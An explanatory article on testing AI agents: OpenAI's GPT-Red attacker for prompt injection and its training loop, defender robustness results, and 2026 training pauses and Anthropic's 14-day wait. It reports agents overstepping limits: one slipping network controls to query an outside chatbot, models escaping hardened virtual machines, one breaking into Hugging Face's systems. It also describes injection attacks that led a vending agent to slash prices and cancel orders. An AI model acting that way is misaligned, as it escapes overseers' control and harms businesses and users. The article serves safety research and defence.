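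A tester can save the agent's weights, prompt and notes, record what each tool returned, and replay the run, which is often enough to repeat a failure. But the recording doesn't include tool responses to actions the agent didn't take the first time, and the result applies only to that set of notes. With 30 possible notes, each present or absent, there are over a billion sets.

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is about 1 percent over 100 steps and 63 percent over 10,000. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited number of staff began using a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

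### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, applies the idea of a purpose-trained opponent to language models. It mainly looks for prompt injections, text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. An attacker might place one in a web page, email or file that the agent will read.

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo while they trained its adversary. Wallace and colleagues instead trained the attacker and a group of defending models at the same time. Each round has five steps:

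1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, reads the responses and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
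4. The defender works on its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task.
5. Training updates both models.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

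With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack. Using several made it more versatile. The researchers also tried training only the attacker, as Wang and colleagues had done in Go. It became good at beating the defender it trained against but did worse against others, much as the cyclic adversary rarely beat Leela Zero. An attacker trained against nine frozen defenders learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and an attack that worked on one did not always work on the rest.

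GPT-Red can also succeed outside its training tasks. In scenarios from a public contest, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 far more often than human contestants had. It then practiced on a simulation of a vending-machine business that an AI agent runs in OpenAI's office before attacking the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel a customer's order. GPT-Red didn't need unlimited practice against the real system because it had a good enough imitation.

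### Did the defenders become more robust?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.6 had learned to resist more than the attacks it trained on by training it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and testing it on the stronger half. They also held back from training one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which the model works on software with many tools. On these held-out tests, the share of attacks GPT-5.6 resisted rose during training to more than 50 percent, and to 89 percent on the best test. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors.

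GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the contest, after the researchers corrected one grading mistake. It resisted 95.9 percent of a difficult class of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent. Other parts of the models' training had also changed, so GPT-Red may not account for all of that improvement.

The researchers then had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 directly in the contest scenarios, and it succeeded in fewer than 4 percent of attempts. That is a low rate for such a strong attacker, but at 4 percent, an attacker with 25 independent attempts would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers would probably do worse, because the test left out the other protections that OpenAI places around its models.

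There is less evidence about new attackers. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and the main experiments don't include an attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6. The test behind the 4 percent figure is therefore closer to a retest with an old adversary than to a new attack. KataGo's first repair also held against its original adversary until that adversary trained further. GPT-Red is a harder test than the original Go adversary was, because it can try an attack, see how GPT-5.6 responds and revise the attack. But further training might still teach it new attacks.

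A smaller experiment in the same study gives some reason to expect that. Wallace and colleagues saved checkpoints of an attacker and a defender as the two trained together, then played them against one another. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. The defender also improved, but the attacker kept finding new methods. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is "far from solved" and plan to keep training stronger attackers.

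### Should the Go results carry over?

The best argument that the lessons should apply to general-purpose agents is that the likely cause of KataGo's failures, a shortage of training examples, has little to do with Go. An agent can meet far more kinds of situation than a Go program can, so its training probably leaves more of them uncovered. Even in Go, where the rules are exact and trials take little compute, nine rounds of attack and defense left a program that a new adversary could beat. OpenAI's models fit this pattern. OpenAI had trained every model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, but GPT-Red still found attacks that worked on all of them up to GPT-5.5.

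On the other hand, language models may learn more from each repair. Their developers can state a general rule, such as "don't follow instructions in a web page," and train the model to apply it. Nobody can tell KataGo in words to count each liberty once. GPT-5.6 became more robust in agentic coding without training on attacks from that area. KataGo, after its first repair, kept losing rings that formed in a different part of the board. This is encouraging, though a fair comparison would need an attacker trained against GPT-5.6.

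An agent's developers can also limit what an attacker gains by restricting the agent's tools, having a person approve risky actions, or running a second model that monitors for problems. The agent can stop and ask for guidance, while KataGo has to choose a move every turn. An attacker may also control less of what the agent sees. GPT-Red could usually change only one tool result or a few files, whereas a Go opponent makes half the moves.

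The Go results don't cover harm that occurs without an attacker. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July without anyone tricking it into doing so. An adversary trained to fool that model with malicious text might never have revealed the problem, so testers also need to watch what agents do on ordinary long tasks.

There is no reason to expect the numbers from Go, such as a 97 percent win rate or attacks that took 18 times as many resources as repairs, to hold for agents. It seems much more likely that agents, like Go systems, can beat every known attack and still lose to the next one. OpenAI could check this by freezing GPT-5.6, training GPT-Red further against it with a fixed amount of computing, and publishing GPT-Red's success rate.

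### Pauses, freezes and waits

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) both interrupted their work for safety reasons. News reports often call any such stop a pause, but stops can affect testing in different ways.

| Type of stop | What stops | Effect on testing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training that would add new capability | None by itself, and testing may stop too | OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 |
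| Freeze | Changes to the version under test | The results describe one known version | A saved checkpoint |
| Wait | Some use of a finished model | Testers have time before that use begins | Anthropic's 14 days |

A developer can freeze a checkpoint and test it while training continues on another copy. It can also pause all training without testing anything.

OpenAI's September pause began after an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. The weights didn't change during the pause, but its purpose was to find the cause and block the route in two independent places, not to test the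 models.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how training resumed with stronger containment. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Frontier training now runs offline, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

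An earlier pause left more room for testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale. The smaller runs produce different weights, so testing them can suggest how the large run will behave but can't measure its behavior. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

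### Reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff and release to the public. To move to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model outside isolation, the company tests how it behaves and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security limits. Others replay records of employees' past work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see what the new model tends to do.

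When staff use the model, it has access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. The same weights can now do things they couldn't do in isolation, so a good result from the research stage isn't enough.

Before release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and outside groups test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use, which may reveal failures that the planned tests didn't cover. If OpenAI trained the model further after these tests, it would need to repeat them, just as a Go network would need retesting after more training.

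### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three further stops. One was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. This delay is a pause, since there is no new model to test until training starts. Another stop was a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports.

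The third stop is a 14-day wait after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer.

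Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait far too short. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, so the waits would add 12 weeks in total. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants developers to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international agreement.

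Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks developers need to slow down but rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. The disagreement is partly about how to use the extra time. Two weeks may be enough to run existing tests, but it is very little if researchers first have to work out how to make such systems safe.

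Fourteen days is also short for finding an unknown weakness. The ring attack on KataGo took up to about 2,100 days of computing on one chip, so finishing it in two weeks would take at least 150 chips. Anthropic has far more computing power than that, but people would still have to study the failures and decide what to do about them. If they found a serious fault on day 12 and retrained the model, they would have two days to test the new version unless the 14-day wait restarted.
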